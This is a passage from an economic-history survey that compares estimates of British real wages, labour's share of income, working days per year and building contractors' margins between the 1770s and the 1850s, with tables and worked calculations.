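| Share of income | 1759 | 1798 | 1846 | 1867 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 59.1% | 56.6% | 56.6% | 55.1% |
| Capital | 14.3% | 25.4% | 33.2% | 38.6% |
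| Land | 26.6% | 18.0% | 10.2% | 6.3% |

Labour's share was the same in 1846 as in 1798, the two dates that come closest to spanning the pause. Because the tables give incomes at the prices of the time, neither the cost-of-living index nor the GDP deflator affects the result. The tables are still rough evidence, because their compilers had to guess at many incomes, and an error of a few percentage points in either year could hide a modest rise or fall. Errors of that size would be much less likely to hide a drop to 44 per cent by 1860.

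Crafts regarded the 56.6 per cent for 1846 as support for his estimate of 59.2 per cent for 1840, but it fits less well with his 65.3 per cent for 1850. The social tables suggest that labour's share was flat, whereas Crafts and Clark found an increase.

Federico and colleagues estimated that the real share for England reached its lowest point around 1798, after a long decline, and recovered somewhat to 46.5 per cent by 1838. These estimates are 25-year averages, so they cannot date the turn precisely. They also rest on Clark's wages and a bare subsistence budget, so they are not an independent check on the pessimists' data. Even so, they place the low point before the years in which capital's share surges in Allen's model.

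All these estimates depend on how historians treat people who were not wage earners. Allen assumed that salaried and self-employed people made up a constant 16 per cent of the workforce, and Crafts used manual workers' earnings to measure the growth of all labour income. But in Allen's later work on the social tables, lower-middle-class families rose from 8.6 per cent of all families in 1798 to 15.4 per cent in 1846. If many of them lived on salaries higher than a manual wage, both Allen and Crafts understated the growth of labour's income. *Labour market concentration since the British Industrial Revolution*, a note from the British economic statistics research centre ESCoE, gives a similar warning about the self-employed in long-run estimates of labour's share.

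### Landlords' loss

If labour's share of income was roughly stable, capital's share must have grown at the expense of land's. On Crafts's figures, capital's share rose from 17.2 per cent in 1770 to 31.3 per cent in 1860, while land's fell from 21.8 to 8.5 per cent. He described this as a transfer from the "vieux riche" to the "nouveau riche". The social tables show the same shift between 1798 and 1846, when land's share fell by 7.8 percentage points and capital's rose by the same amount.

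A long decline in land's share makes sense in an industrializing country, because farmland hardly grew while the rest of the economy grew a great deal. Engels was right that industrialists had become much richer as a class, but this evidence suggests they had mostly displaced landowners at the top. Some landowners presumably shared in the gains, since those who bought railway shares would have received income from both land and capital.

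The timing of the exchange is less certain. Crafts took land's share from Allen, whose figures fall from 18.3 per cent in 1800 to 15.1 per cent in 1830. But elsewhere in the same paper, Crafts reports that rents rose by 1.6 per cent a year over those decades, as fast as GDP, and that the area of land grew slightly. On those figures, land's share would hardly have changed by 1830, and capital's would have been about three percentage points lower than he estimated. Labour's share would be unaffected, because Crafts calculated it without using rents or profits.

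His profit rate also rises too early for Allen's theory. It goes from 9.8 per cent in 1770 to 15.3 per cent in 1800, then stays near that level, at 15.9 per cent in 1840. In Allen's model, faster technical progress after 1800 makes capital scarce and doubles its return.

With Crafts's income shares, the savings equation gives investment of 7.6 per cent of GDP in 1800 and 7.3 per cent in 1840, whereas Allen reported that actual investment had risen to about 11 per cent by the 1830s and 1840s. Allen had fitted the equation to his own shares, so this is not a fair test of the exact numbers. It does show that his account of investment needs either a large shift of income towards capitalists or a reason why they saved more of their income.

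### What remains of the pause

Crafts's recalculation does not change the finding that living standards grew slowly, because he used Allen's own series for the consumption wage, which measures what an average wage could buy. Between 1790 and 1830, the consumption wage rose by less than 5 per cent, while output per worker rose by 20 per cent. The product wage, which measures what employers paid for labour relative to the price of what it made, rose by 27 per cent.

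The gap then closed quite quickly. By 1840 output per worker was 44 per cent above its 1770 level and the consumption wage was 27 per cent above. By 1850 the figures were 54 and 49 per cent. Crafts suggested that if historians wanted to use the name "Engels' pause" for labour's share, it should refer to the late eighteenth century, when the share fell from 61.0 to 55.8 per cent. This fits the figures, although the name would be odd for that period because Engels was writing about the 1840s.

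Allen commented on an earlier version of Crafts's paper but has apparently not published a direct reply. In *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, Allen (2021) repeated that the average real wage was flat from 1770 to 1840 while output per worker rose. He also wrote that profits take a larger share whenever output per worker grows faster than the average wage. This is true of the product wage but not necessarily of the consumption wage.

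Allen now rejected Solow's model, however, partly because it implies that wages and output per worker grow at the same rate, which he thought had not happened in the Industrial Revolution or since the 1970s. He instead described competition between factories and hand trades. In Lancashire, builders' real wages rose, and so did those of men in cotton mills after a dip during the French wars. Farm workers' pay stayed about the same, and handloom weavers' earnings collapsed. Weavers who gave up weaving moved into other hand trades, such as stocking knitting, and pushed down pay there too. Allen argued that these losses cancelled the gains, and that the average real wage could rise only once factories had replaced the hand trades.

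This explanation works better for a historian who accepts Crafts's figures, because falling pay in the hand trades can hold down the average wage without capital becoming scarce or profits doubling. It also predicts that workers in different trades fared very differently over the same decades, which a national average cannot show.

Population growth could also explain slow real-wage growth without a falling labour share. Britain's population grew by about 0.36 per cent a year between 1700 and 1770 and by 1.13 per cent a year over the next fifty years. Crafts calculated that in the earlier economy the additional people would have reduced real wages by about a quarter. Instead, wages rose by about 12 per cent. Crafts and Mills (2022) modelled the relationship between population and wages in England from 1570 to 1850 and estimated that the rate of population growth at which real wages would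 stay constant rose from 0.4 per cent a year before 1760 to 1.5 per cent afterwards. They attributed the very slow growth of real wages largely to sudden increases in population growth that the economy had not caused. Allen's simulation without population growth had also suggested that population growth held wages down, although in his model it did so by making capital scarcer.

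## Days worked, contractors' pay and family income, 2011 to 2025

Estimates of yearly income based on day rates also depend on an assumed number of working days. Since 2011 historians have tried to replace that assumption with evidence. Separately, Stephenson (2016) argues in *Real contracts and mistaken wages* that the best-known London day rates were not wages.

### The 250-day year

To estimate annual earnings, Allen multiplied the day wage by 250 for most of the places he compared, and other historians have used 250 or 260. A year of 250 days means a five-day week with two weeks' holiday, which is closer to modern office work than to eighteenth-century farm work. The medievalist John Hatcher objected that day work was not always available for that many days, and that some medieval workers stopped once they had earned what they needed.

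Scattered evidence on the length of the working year ranges from 165 days in some late medieval cases to 330 during the Industrial Revolution. *Unreal wages?* puts the possible error at about 30 per cent in either direction. A constant error would distort the level of income but not its growth. But if the working year lengthened from 250 days to 330 while the real day wage stayed the same, yearly income rose by about a third, and the usual calculation, which assumes a fixed number of days, shows no gain.

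In 2011 Allen and Jacob Weisdorf calculated how many days a year a London building worker needed to work to afford a fixed basket of goods. They found that the number rose to as much as 270 by the end of the eighteenth century. He may have worked fewer days than that, because his family could have eaten worse or his wife could have earned more.

Hans-Joachim Voth had used more direct evidence, the statements of London court witnesses about when they started and stopped work. He estimated that Londoners worked 208 days a year in the 1750s and 306 in 1800 (summarized in Stephenson 2018, *Looking for work?*). Many people in the 1750s took Mondays off, a custom known as Saint Monday, which had largely disappeared by 1800.

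### Men hired by the year

Humphries and Weisdorf addressed this by using yearly pay. The published version of *Unreal wages?* uses 6,800 payments to unskilled men in England outside London between 1260 and 1850. The men include farm servants, footmen, coachmen and grooms' helpers, but not stewards, cooks or anyone else with special training or responsibility.

Most of these men lived with their employer, who fed them, so the cash wage was only part of their pay. Humphries and Weisdorf valued the rest at the price of Allen's "respectability" basket for one adult. The basket provides 2,500 calories a day, mostly from bread, with some meat, cheese and beer, and includes linen, candles, fuel and an allowance for rent. In the 1840s the average cash wage was about £22 9s. a year and the basket cost £7 18s., so total income was about £30 7s.

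They then divided this total by the cost of the same basket to allow for prices:

real income = (cash wage + basket) ÷ basket = 1 + cash wage ÷ basket

For the 1840s the formula gives 3.83 baskets. It counts board and lodging as exactly one basket in every year, so any measured change comes entirely from cash. If employers began to feed their servants better, the series would not show it. Humphries and Weisdorf checked the valuation against records of employers who paid money in place of board. Their only such record for the Industrial Revolution, from the 1790s, values the benefits at 54 per cent more than the basket. If board had been worth that much throughout, real income would have risen by 27 per cent between the 1780s and the 1840s, instead of 33 per cent.

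They calculated the number of days worked per year by dividing yearly income by the day wage, a method borrowed from Clark and Ysbrand van der Werf. A man on £30 7s. a year earned as much as a day labourer could earn in 353 days at Clark's farm wage of 20.65d. a day. The table shows the same calculation for other decades.

| Decade | Yearly income (pence) | Day wage (pence) | Implied working days | Real income, yearly contracts (baskets) | Real income, day wage × 250 (baskets) |
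|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1370s | 315 | 3.14 | 100 | 1.33 | 3.31 |
| 1650s | 2,038 | 9.86 | 207 | 1.75 | 2.12 |
| 1700s | 2,326 | 9.75 | 239 | 2.03 | 2.13 |
| 1750s | 2,693 | 10.96 | 246 | 2.34 | 2.38 |
| 1780s | 4,054 | 13.29 | 305 | 2.89 | 2.37 |
| 1800s | 6,408 | 20.02 | 320 | 2.86 | 2.24 |
| 1840s | 7,289 | 20.65 | 353 | 3.83 | 2.71 |

In the 2016 draft of *Unreal wages?*, Humphries and Weisdorf put the working year at about 100 days after the Black Death of 1348 and 1349, and about 325 days in the industrial period. They found that real yearly income grew continuously from about 1650. The published version puts the start of this growth about half a century earlier.

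The new series tracks national output much better than day wages do. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, GDP per head rose by 40 per cent and real income on yearly contracts by 33 per cent, while the day wage multiplied by 250 days rose by only 14 per cent. If the men on yearly contracts were typical, most of the gap that Allen had explained by rising profits disappears. Humphries and Weisdorf estimate that labour's share fell below 60 per cent during early industrialization and recovered to about 65 per cent by 1850. Because they compared income measured in consumption baskets with real GDP, their estimate is of what Federico and colleagues call the real share, not labour's share of money income.

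The implied working years are too long to take literally. A man who worked six days a week with no holidays worked 313 days a year, and the implied figure is higher than that in every decade from 1800. Adding Clark's 8.6 per cent allowance for harvest pay to the day wage lowers the 1840s figure from 353 days to 325, which is still above 313. A man who looked after horses presumably worked some Sundays, though.

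The evidence is also thinnest for the decades that matter most to the Industrial Revolution debate. Of the 6,800 payments, 29 come from the 1800s and 20 from the 1840s. Between the 1790s and the 1800s the average cash wage rose by 57 per cent, while the day wage rose by 28 per cent. Humphries and Weisdorf adjusted for region and type of work using separate regressions for the years before and after 1800, so the jump in the cash wage coincides with the switch between regressions. Some of the jump may also reflect a change in who appears in the records.

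### Whether workers could choose their contract

Dividing yearly income by the day wage gives the number of days worked per year only if day labourers and yearly servants earned about the same over twelve months. Humphries and Weisdorf argue that competition kept these earnings close. If yearly service paid more, day labourers would look for places as servants and farmers would hire by the day instead.

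The farmer Robert Loder worked out what it cost him to feed his servants and decided to keep as few as he could. Henry Best hired between five and nine servants a year, and most left after one term, so servants were evidently comparing employers. But a man with a wife and children could rarely live in his employer's house, which closed much of yearly service to the largest group of adult workers.

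Labour law also makes the estimates for the decades after the Black Death less reliable. Day wages rose sharply when labour became scarce, but the state tried to force workers into yearly contracts at the old rates. On the Berkeley estate in Gloucestershire, auditors refused to allow higher cash pay for full-time servants until the 1360s. A low yearly wage divided by a high day wage gives a small number of days even if nobody was working less. Humphries and Weisdorf accept that if yearly workers took substantially lower pay in return for security, the working year just after the plague was 130 to 140 days. Clark and McComb's evidence on the cost of workers' meals also counts against a 100-day year, so the post-plague estimate is the weakest.

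Humphries and Weisdorf tested their assumption for the years from 1700 by supposing that day labourers earned 5 per cent more a year than servants, and that servants' share of hired workers fell to 16 per cent by the 1850s. The trend in average income hardly changed, but the test could not have changed it much because the assumed premium was constant.

A harder test would assume that day labourers' earnings fell behind those of yearly servants. The population was growing fast, and farmers had to keep yearly servants through the winter but could send day labourers home. Suppose that the two groups earned the same in the 1780s but that day labourers earned 15 per cent less by the 1840s. The estimate of their working year in the 1840s then falls from 353 days to 300, slightly below its level in the 1780s, and the gain in the average worker's real income falls from 33 per cent to about 16. The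 15 per cent is hypothetical, but it isn't unreasonably large for a period in which Feinstein put average unemployment at 8 per cent.

### What London's building accounts recorded

Elizabeth Gilboy, whose price index Ashton had criticized, also collected many of the eighteenth-century building wages that later historians used, including Phelps Brown and Hopkins, Lindert and Williamson, and Feinstein. Her London figures came largely from the papers of institutions such as Westminster Abbey and Greenwich Hospital. A typical document, a bill of December 1700 from the mason Edward Strong, lists the men's names, the days each had worked, and a rate of 2s. 6d. or 20d. a day.

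Stephenson showed that the day rates recorded for London building workers were what contractors charged their clients, not what the workers were paid. The contractor had to cover his costs out of these rates before he paid anybody. By the middle of the seventeenth century, London's big institutions had stopped hiring building workers directly and gave the work to contractors, some of them very rich. The Strong family's contracts at Greenwich alone came to about £55,000.

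Clients at Westminster and Greenwich typically paid contractors 15 to 30 months after the work, so contractors had to borrow to pay their men each week. Clients also reduced bills when they disliked the work, cutting Strong's day bills at Greenwich by 15 per cent on average. Contractors also paid for overseers, measurers, clerks, premises and tools. Stephenson estimated that these costs took between 19.5 and 26 per cent of a bill for day work, or 29.5 to 36 per cent with a profit of 10 per cent.

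One contractor's surviving pay books provide direct evidence for this calculation. William Kempster, a mason who worked on the south-west tower of St Paul's Cathedral, recorded what he paid each man every week. He charged the cathedral 30d. a day for a mason, while the median mason received 26d. between October 1700 and October 1701. Individual averages ranged from 21d. to 37d. The carpentry contractor Richard Jennings told an inquiry in 1711 that he charged 15s. a week for his carpenters and paid them 11s. on average, which is 27 per cent less.

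Stephenson concludes that London builders earned 20 to 30 per cent less than historians had thought. She compares the 26d. that Kempster paid masons with an average of 32.8d. in Jeremy Boulton's London series, a gap of 21 per cent. For labourers she compares 17d. with 25d., a gap of 32 per cent. Kempster kept only 4d. of the 30d. he charged for a median mason, or 13 per cent. The rest of the gap for masons arises because other contractors charged more than he did, and they may have paid more too. It seems to me beyond reasonable doubt that contractors kept a margin, but estimates of its average size rest on very few records.

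Allen (2018), in *Real wages once more*, replied to the article version, Stephenson (2017), *‘Real’ wages?*. He found her case for a 20 to 30 per cent overstatement unpersuasive. He also argued that any corrections her evidence did require would not significantly change England's position relative to the rest of the world, so his explanation of the Industrial Revolution still held. Stephenson (2018), in *Mistaken wages*, answered that the day rates he relied on were not wages, and that his new piece-rate evidence could not show that England had a high-wage economy either. On her comparisons, English pay was no higher than elsewhere in Europe.

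The effect of a 25 per cent cut to London wages depends on which places London is compared with. The cut lowers Allen's early eighteenth-century figure for London labourers from three times subsistence to 2.25, still more than double his figure for northern Italy. But Stephenson (2017), in *On archives, macroeconomics and labour markets*, found that the same cut moved London from the top of the advanced economies of north-west Europe to the lower end. That ranking assumes that the records of Amsterdam and the other cities show what workers received. If contractors wrote some of those records too, the wages in them need a similar cut.

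The argument matters much less for the growth of British wages after 1770. If contractors always kept a quarter of the day rate, pay was a quarter lower in every year and grew just as fast. The growth estimate changes only if the margin changed or if historians treated it differently in different periods. Clark, for instance, took 10 per cent off builders' rates before 1815. If he should have taken off 25 per cent, his early wages are 20 per cent too high and he understates later growth. But Stephenson also cites evidence that nineteenth-century builders marked up wages by 20 per cent. If they did, the later figures need cutting too, and the two corrections largely cancel.

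### Days at St Paul's

Kempster's books also show how often his men came to work, which no other known record does for London builders of the period. Stephenson extracted data for five separate years between 1700 and 1709, covering 179 men. The average number of days a man worked for Kempster ranged from 113 to 167 a year. Only five men consistently worked more than 250 days.

These averages do not cover a man's whole working year, because two-thirds of the men appear in only one year's records and presumably had other employers. Stephenson therefore estimated an upper limit on the days a man could work in a year. Kempster's team was active for about 48.2 weeks a year, with a break in January, and men who were on site worked about 5.2 days a week, which gives 250.6 days. Very few men can have had work in all of those weeks, so the typical year was probably shorter. The plasterers on the cathedral's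 dome were a more settled team, and even they averaged far fewer than 250 days.

Stephenson presents this as evidence against a long working year. It conflicts less with *Unreal wages?* than one might expect, since Humphries and Weisdorf's figures for 1700 to 1710 imply 239 days. The 5.2 days a week is harder to fit with Voth, because it leaves little room for regular Mondays off. Kempster's last book ends in 1709, so it can't be used to test whether men worked more in 1840 than in 1780. For that, someone would need to find a pay book of the same quality from the 1830s.

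### What an extra day of work was worth

Taken at face value, the yearly contracts divide the gain between the 1780s and the 1840s almost equally between better pay and more work. A day's pay bought 14 per cent more, and the implied working year rose by 16 per cent, from 305 days to 353:

1.14 × 1.16 = 1.33 (rounded from unrounded figures)

A man with a third more income could buy a third more, but whether he was a third better off depends on how much he valued the 48 days off he gave up. If a day off was worth exactly a day's pay to him, the extra work left him no better or worse off, and his gain was only the 14 per cent.

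The historian Jan de Vries argued that people worked more because they wanted the new goods on sale, such as tea, sugar and printed cottons, and he called the change an "industrious revolution". Someone who chooses to work an extra day presumably values the wage more than a day of rest, so on this account the gain lies between 14 and 33 per cent. The gain for a labourer who had been out of work and now found some also lies in that range, nearer the upper figure. E. P. Thompson instead described employers imposing a discipline that workers resented. A man who had to work longer because his employer insisted, or because he had more children to feed, may have gained less than 14 per cent. Humphries and Weisdorf call the choice between these accounts the key unanswered question. Feinstein measured a rise in dependants per worker, which suggests that people worked more at least partly out of need.

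A longer working year is also a reason to expect day wages to rise more slowly than GDP per head. If GDP per head rose by 40 per cent and people worked 16 per cent more days, output per head for each day worked rose by only about 21 per cent. Compared with that, a 14 per cent rise in the real day wage no longer looks like stagnation during rapid progress.

### Women, children and the family budget

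All these series describe men. Humphries and Weisdorf published a series for women's wages in 2015, and Sara Horrell and Humphries published one for children's wages in 2019. Humphries and Weisdorf found almost no gap between men's and women's yearly pay before the Black Death, but around 1450 and again around 1800 men earned at least twice as much as women. Allen quotes figures for British cotton mills in 1833, where men averaged 210d. a week, women 97d. and children 60d.

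For most of the period, a labouring family could not live respectably on the man's wage alone. Allen counts a couple with three children as 3.25 adults, because a child consumes about half as much as an adult, so the family needed 3.25 baskets. Real income on yearly contracts was 2.89 baskets in the 1780s and did not pass 3.25 until the 1820s, when it reached 3.62. Until then, another member had to earn or the family had to go without part of the basket.

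Horrell and Humphries found in household budgets that men usually brought in 70 to 80 per cent of family income and women and children around 20 per cent, nearly all of it from the children. Allen cited this in defence of starting from men's wages, together with Humphries' finding that 433 of 584 boys in working-class autobiographies grew up with their father present. Both points are fair, but about a quarter of the boys had no father at home, and a series of men's wages does not show how those boys' families lived.

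Even in a family with a father, his wage and the family's income can change by different amounts. Suppose he earned 75 per cent of the family's income in the 1780s and his real pay then rose by 33 per cent. If his wife's and children's earnings stayed the same, family income rose by 25 per cent. If they stopped earning, the family gained nothing, because 0.75 × 1.33 is about 1. Few families can have lost all of those earnings, but a household that had depended on hand-spinning might have come close. *Losing the thread* (Humphries and Schneider, 2020) places hand-spinning outside Allen's high-wage economy.

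### Wages as evidence of when growth began

Economists also use the wage series to estimate productivity for centuries when nobody measured output. *When Did Growth Begin?* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2025) does this for England from 1250 to 1870. Real wages alone are a poor guide to productivity because repeated plagues cut the population and made the surviving workers scarce and expensive. The paper therefore separates the effects of population and productivity on wages, as Clark had tried to do by comparing wages with population.

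They found no productivity growth before 1600, then 2 per cent a decade until 1800 and 5 per cent a decade between 1810 and 1860. Clark had dated the start of growth to around 1640, and Humphries and Weisdorf's yearly incomes begin to rise at about the same time. All three estimates put the start in the seventeenth century, well before the cotton mills, but they all rely on English wage records and share some of those records' faults.

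Versions of *When Did Growth Begin?* differ less on when growth began than on how fast it was. A 2021 post of the same name on the economics blog Marginal Revolution quotes a version of the paper's abstract with growth of 4 per cent a decade between 1600 and 1810. Another draft of the paper has 3 per cent until 1760 and 6 per cent from 1770. Compounded over two centuries, growth of 4 per cent a decade more than doubles productivity, while 2 per cent raises it by about half.

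For the Industrial Revolution, Bouscasse and colleagues attribute stagnant real wages to rapid population growth, as Crafts and Mills did. They also find that much of the acceleration in output came from land becoming less important in production rather than from faster productivity growth. An economy that depends less on a fixed supply of farmland can absorb more workers before wages fall.

Longer working years would have pushed day wages down, as a larger population would. If every labourer works 16 per cent more days, employers have as much extra labour to hire as if the workforce had grown by 16 per cent. In a model that counted people but not days, this effect would look like weak productivity growth, so the length of the working year affects estimates of technical progress as well as income.

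## What each series implies for the years 1780 to 1840

Crafts reported how much the real consumption wage rose between 1780 and 1840 in four of the main series. Output per worker rose by 38.4 per cent over the same period. The last column of the table divides each wage index by the output index, with both set to 1 in 1780. For Feinstein's series, this gives 1.12 ÷ 1.384 = 0.81.

| Series | Workers covered | Rise in real consumption wage | Wage index ÷ output index |
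|---|---|---|---|
| Feinstein | Manual workers, Great Britain | 12% | 0.81 |
| Allen | The same | 18% | 0.85 |
| Humphries and Weisdorf | Unskilled men hired by the year, England | 35% | 0.98 |
| Clark | All earners, England | 46.5% | 1.06 |
| Lindert and Williamson, 1781–1835 | Blue-collar men, England and Wales | 68% | 1.30 |

Lindert and Williamson have no figure for 1840, so their row stops at 1835. Output per worker in 1835 is assumed to be halfway between its 1830 and 1840 levels.

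Dividing the indices is safer than dividing the percentage gains. Frey gives gains of 46 per cent for output and 12 per cent for wages. The ratio of the indices is 1.12 ÷ 1.46, or 0.77, so wages fell behind output by a little under a quarter. The ratio of the gains is 3.8, which readers might take to mean that workers missed out on nearly everything. Ratios of gains also become meaningless when the gains are small, as between 1800 and 1820, when output per worker rose by 1.8 per cent and Allen's real wage by 2.1 per cent.

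### What the ratios mean

Feinstein's series implies that real wages fell by about a fifth relative to output per worker between 1780 and 1840. This fall is the basis for the idea of Engels' pause. Allen's ratio of 0.85 implies a smaller fall, of 15%. Humphries and Weisdorf's 0.98 implies that yearly income almost kept up with output, although by their account men had to work more days to earn it. Clark's 1.06 implies that wages grew slightly more than output per worker.

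Lindert and Williamson's ratio of 1.30 is as hard to reconcile with the growth of output as the gain they estimate up to 1851. Their later revision of the price index would lower the ratio to about 1.15 if the full revision applied by 1835.

None of these ratios measures labour's share of income, because the wage indices use consumer prices. Feinstein and Allen used the same money earnings, which imply the same labour share, so the difference between their ratios of 0.81 and 0.85 comes entirely from the cost-of-living index. Labour's share can rise even when the ratio is well below 1. Crafts calculated a rise from 56.8 to 59.2 per cent using the same earnings and the GDP deflator.

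Using Allen's prices, the cost of living rose by about 19 per cent relative to the deflator between 1780 and 1840. Adding 19 per cent to every figure in the column would not correct them all, because Clark's cost-of-living index rose less than Allen's. In Clark's national accounts, labour's share rose from 60.3 per cent in 1780 to 64.5 per cent in 1840.

The ratios also mix daily and yearly pay. Humphries and Weisdorf's ratio uses yearly income, while Clark's uses the day wage. If the working year lengthened by 16 per cent, as the yearly contracts imply, Clark's figures give a rise in real yearly income of about 70 per cent, and his ratio rises to 1.23. Anyone who accepts both Clark's wages and the longer working year has to explain why workers' purchasing power grew so much faster than output. If Feinstein's earnings figures missed the extra days altogether, the same adjustment raises his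 ratio from 0.81 to 0.94, which would remove about two-thirds of the gap without any change in how employers and workers divided the proceeds.

### Moving the start and end years

The endpoints 1780 and 1840 are conventional, but others are just as reasonable. The next table uses Crafts's figures throughout, with Allen's series as the consumption wage. With Crafts's five-year averages, Allen's series rises by 21 per cent from 1780 to 1840, rather than 18 per cent.

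| Period | Output per worker | Consumption wage | Product wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1770–1840 | up 44% | up 27% | up 40% |
| 1780–1840 | up 38% | up 21% | up 44% |
| 1790–1840 | up 38% | up 16% | up 43% |
| 1800–1840 | up 26% | up 16% | up 34% |
| 1780–1820 | up 11% | up 6% | up 16% |
| 1780–1850 | up 48% | up 42% | up 70% |
| 1800–1850 | up 36% | up 36% | up 59% |

Between 1780 and 1840, the product wage rose by 44 per cent and output per worker by 38 per cent, which implies a small rise in labour's share. Between 1770 and 1840, the product wage rose by 39.8 per cent and output per worker by 43.9 per cent, which implies a small fall. The results differ because the product wage fell by 3 per cent during the 1770s while output per worker rose by 4 per cent. Given how uncertain the data are, both changes in labour's share are too small to support much of an argument.

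Crafts writes that between 1780 and 1850 the product wage rose by 65.3 per cent and output per worker by 54.3 per cent, but in his table these are the gains since 1770. The gains since 1780 are 70 and 48 per cent, so the error halves the amount by which wage growth exceeded output growth.

The consumption wage is more sensitive to the end year. Between 1780 and 1840 it fell well behind output, but by 1850 it had made up most of the difference, and between 1800 and 1850 the two grew equally. The year 1840 is a poor endpoint because a five-year average centred on it covers the depression of 1838 to 1842. Koot quotes Feinstein's finding that earnings, after allowing for unemployment, fell back in those years. The gain since about 1780 in Feinstein's series was 12 per cent by 1840 and 37 per cent by mid-century, and the ratio of his series to output rose from 0.81 to 0.92 between those two dates.

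A later end year does not always support the optimists. Feinstein's series shows a gain since 1810 of 32 per cent at mid-century but only 24 per cent five years later, after wartime prices had reduced real wages again. An author could make workers' gains look considerably larger or smaller just by choosing the chart's last year.

The gains in Clark's series and in Humphries and Weisdorf's depend less on the starting date, because real pay in both hardly changed between the 1780s and the first decade of the nineteenth century. In Clark's later figures, real earnings rose by 49 per cent from the 1780s to the 1840s and by 48 per cent from the second starting date. In Humphries and Weisdorf's series for yearly contracts, the corresponding gains are 33 and 34 per cent.

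### Data the series share

The four gains that Crafts compared average 28 per cent, but this average counts Feinstein's money earnings twice, because Allen used them too. Allen also built his price index from parts of Feinstein's and Clark's. When his results are close to Feinstein's, the agreement is some evidence about prices but not independent evidence about money earnings.

Humphries and Weisdorf collected their own pay records, so theirs is the most independent evidence on money income. But *Unreal wages?* takes its prices from Allen and the day wages it uses to estimate the working year from Clark. It also borrows the level of labour's share, so only the changes from that level are a result. The published version sets the share at 60 per cent in 1800, citing Allen, while the 2016 draft set it at 70 per cent in 1700.

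Changing the price index makes little difference to the estimated real gain for men on yearly contracts. Between the 1780s and the 1840s, their money income, including board, rose by 80 per cent and the cost of Allen's basket rose by 36 per cent, which gives a real gain of 33 per cent. Clark's cost-of-living index rose by 30 per cent, which would raise the gain to 38 per cent. Most of the remaining difference from Clark's 49 per cent comes from pay, since his money earnings rose by 94 per cent. His national average includes the effect of men leaving farms for better-paid work, which a series for unskilled servants largely leaves out.

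Clark's pay data also overlap with Feinstein's, because both used Bowley's farm wages from the mid-1820s. The correlation between their series in *Average Earnings and Retail Prices, UK, 1209-2010* is therefore weaker support for either series than it first appears.

All the ratios to output use the GDP estimates by Broadberry and his colleagues as their denominator. If those estimates are wrong, every ratio is wrong in the same direction, and comparing the wage series with one another will not reveal the error. With the 46 per cent that Allen used for output in 2009, the first four ratios become 0.77, 0.81, 0.92 and 1.00. Workers in Clark's series then only keep pace with output, and those in Humphries and Weisdorf's fall somewhat behind.

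Historians' errors about output have been larger than the difference between Feinstein's and Clark's figures for real-wage growth over sixty years. According to Crafts, Deane and Cole's 1962 estimates had output per worker growing at 1.3 per cent a year between 1800 and 1830. The newer figure is 0.31 per cent. Over the thirty years, the old rate gives total growth of 47 per cent and the new one about 10 per cent.

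Crafts kept Feinstein's earnings and wrote that there was no good reason to prefer the wage data of Clark or of Humphries and Weisdorf. Keeping Feinstein's earnings was a sensible way to test Allen's conclusion on Allen's own evidence. It does not settle which wages are right, because having no reason to prefer the other series does not show that Feinstein's is more accurate.

### The Bank of England's preferred series

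Many people outside economic history will chart real wages from the Bank of England's long-run dataset without comparing the five series. The dataset is a spreadsheet by Ryland Thomas and Nicholas Dimsdale that covers British wages, prices and output over several centuries. Its preferred real-wage series for 1780 to 1840 is Feinstein's, which shows the smallest gain of the five. The same worksheet also includes Allen's series.

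The compilers had to choose a preferred series, and Feinstein's was a respectable choice that many historians had accepted. The spreadsheet also includes alternatives for careful users. Crafts, for example, took output per worker, Allen's real wages and the components of his product wage from it. But other websites copy the preferred series without the alternatives, which makes it harder to notice that the compilers made a choice.

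Our World in Data's *Real Average Weekly Wages (Bank of England (2017))* (2026) gives a single real-wage series from 1750 to 2015 and describes it in one sentence: "Average weekly earnings are adjusted for inflation." The longer source notes list Feinstein's 1998 article for earnings and both Feinstein and Allen for prices, but do not list Clark. They do not give the year in which one source replaces another, so a reader cannot tell from them whether the series follows Feinstein's 12 per cent, Allen's 18 per cent, or something in between.

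FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, has a chart of real hourly pay titled *Average Weekly Earnings Per Person in the United Kingdom*, which combines the Bank of England's series for earnings, consumer prices and weekly hours. The notes advise users to check the assumptions in the original spreadsheet and add that "in many cases alternative assumptions might be appropriate". This is good advice, but the same wording appears under all three components, and it doesn't mention that using another historian's wages and prices would change a gain of 12 per cent to one of 46.5 per cent.

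DataHub's *A Millennium of Macroeconomic Data for the UK*, a version of the Bank of England's spreadsheet repackaged for programmers, omits the alternative wage series. The script that builds it keeps only the three headline sheets. The annual file has 65 variables but does not use the worksheet with Allen's series. Someone who uses this file to compare wages with output and finds a long pause in wage growth may think of the result as "the Bank of England data", when it depends on which of several historians the Bank preferred.

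### Where the series agree

The series agree most closely about the years before 1810, when they show little change in real pay. From the 1780s to the first decade of the nineteenth century, real pay rose by 1 per cent in Clark's figures and fell by 1 per cent in Humphries and Weisdorf's. Lindert and Williamson's blue-collar index was almost the same in 1810 as in 1781. Allen's rose by 4 per cent between 1780 and 1810, and Feinstein's had barely changed by 1815. This agreement deserves some weight even though the series share data, because it includes the two most optimistic series.

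The dispute over 1780 to 1840 is mainly about the second half of the period. Allen's real wage rose by 16 per cent from 1810 to 1840. Clark's rose by 48 per cent between the first decade of the century and the 1840s, and Lindert and Williamson's rose by 69 per cent between 1810 and 1835. According to Econlib, nearly everyone accepts that growth was slow at best before 1820 and rapid after 1840, and the remaining question is whether the sustained rise began in the 1820s or the 1840s. None of the five series shows a fall in real wages over the sixty years as a whole.

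The series agree only roughly that real wages grew faster from the 1840s. In Allen's series, real wages grew by 0.15 per cent a year from 1800 to 1830 and by 1.01 per cent a year from 1830 to 1860, but most of the later gain came in the 1840s, and wages rose only 4 per cent in the 1850s. Feinstein dated the more substantial gains to the 1860s. In Clark's figures, growth sped up earlier, with real earnings rising by 9 to 12 per cent in every decade from the 1810s to the 1850s. Lindert and Williamson's series ends in 1851 and Humphries and Weisdorf's in 1850, so neither covers later growth.

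A calculation that uses no wage series also supports a substantial gain over the century from 1760 to 1860. Econlib cites older estimates by Crafts in which real income per person doubled, from $399 to $804 in 1970 dollars. The poorest 65 per cent of the population received about 29 per cent of all income in 1760 and about 25 per cent in 1860, so their average income rose by about 74 per cent (2.02 × 25 ÷ 29 ≈ 1.74). The income shares are rough, but the poorest group's share would have had to fall by half, to about 14 per cent, to cancel the gain.

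## Workers and harms that average wages leave out

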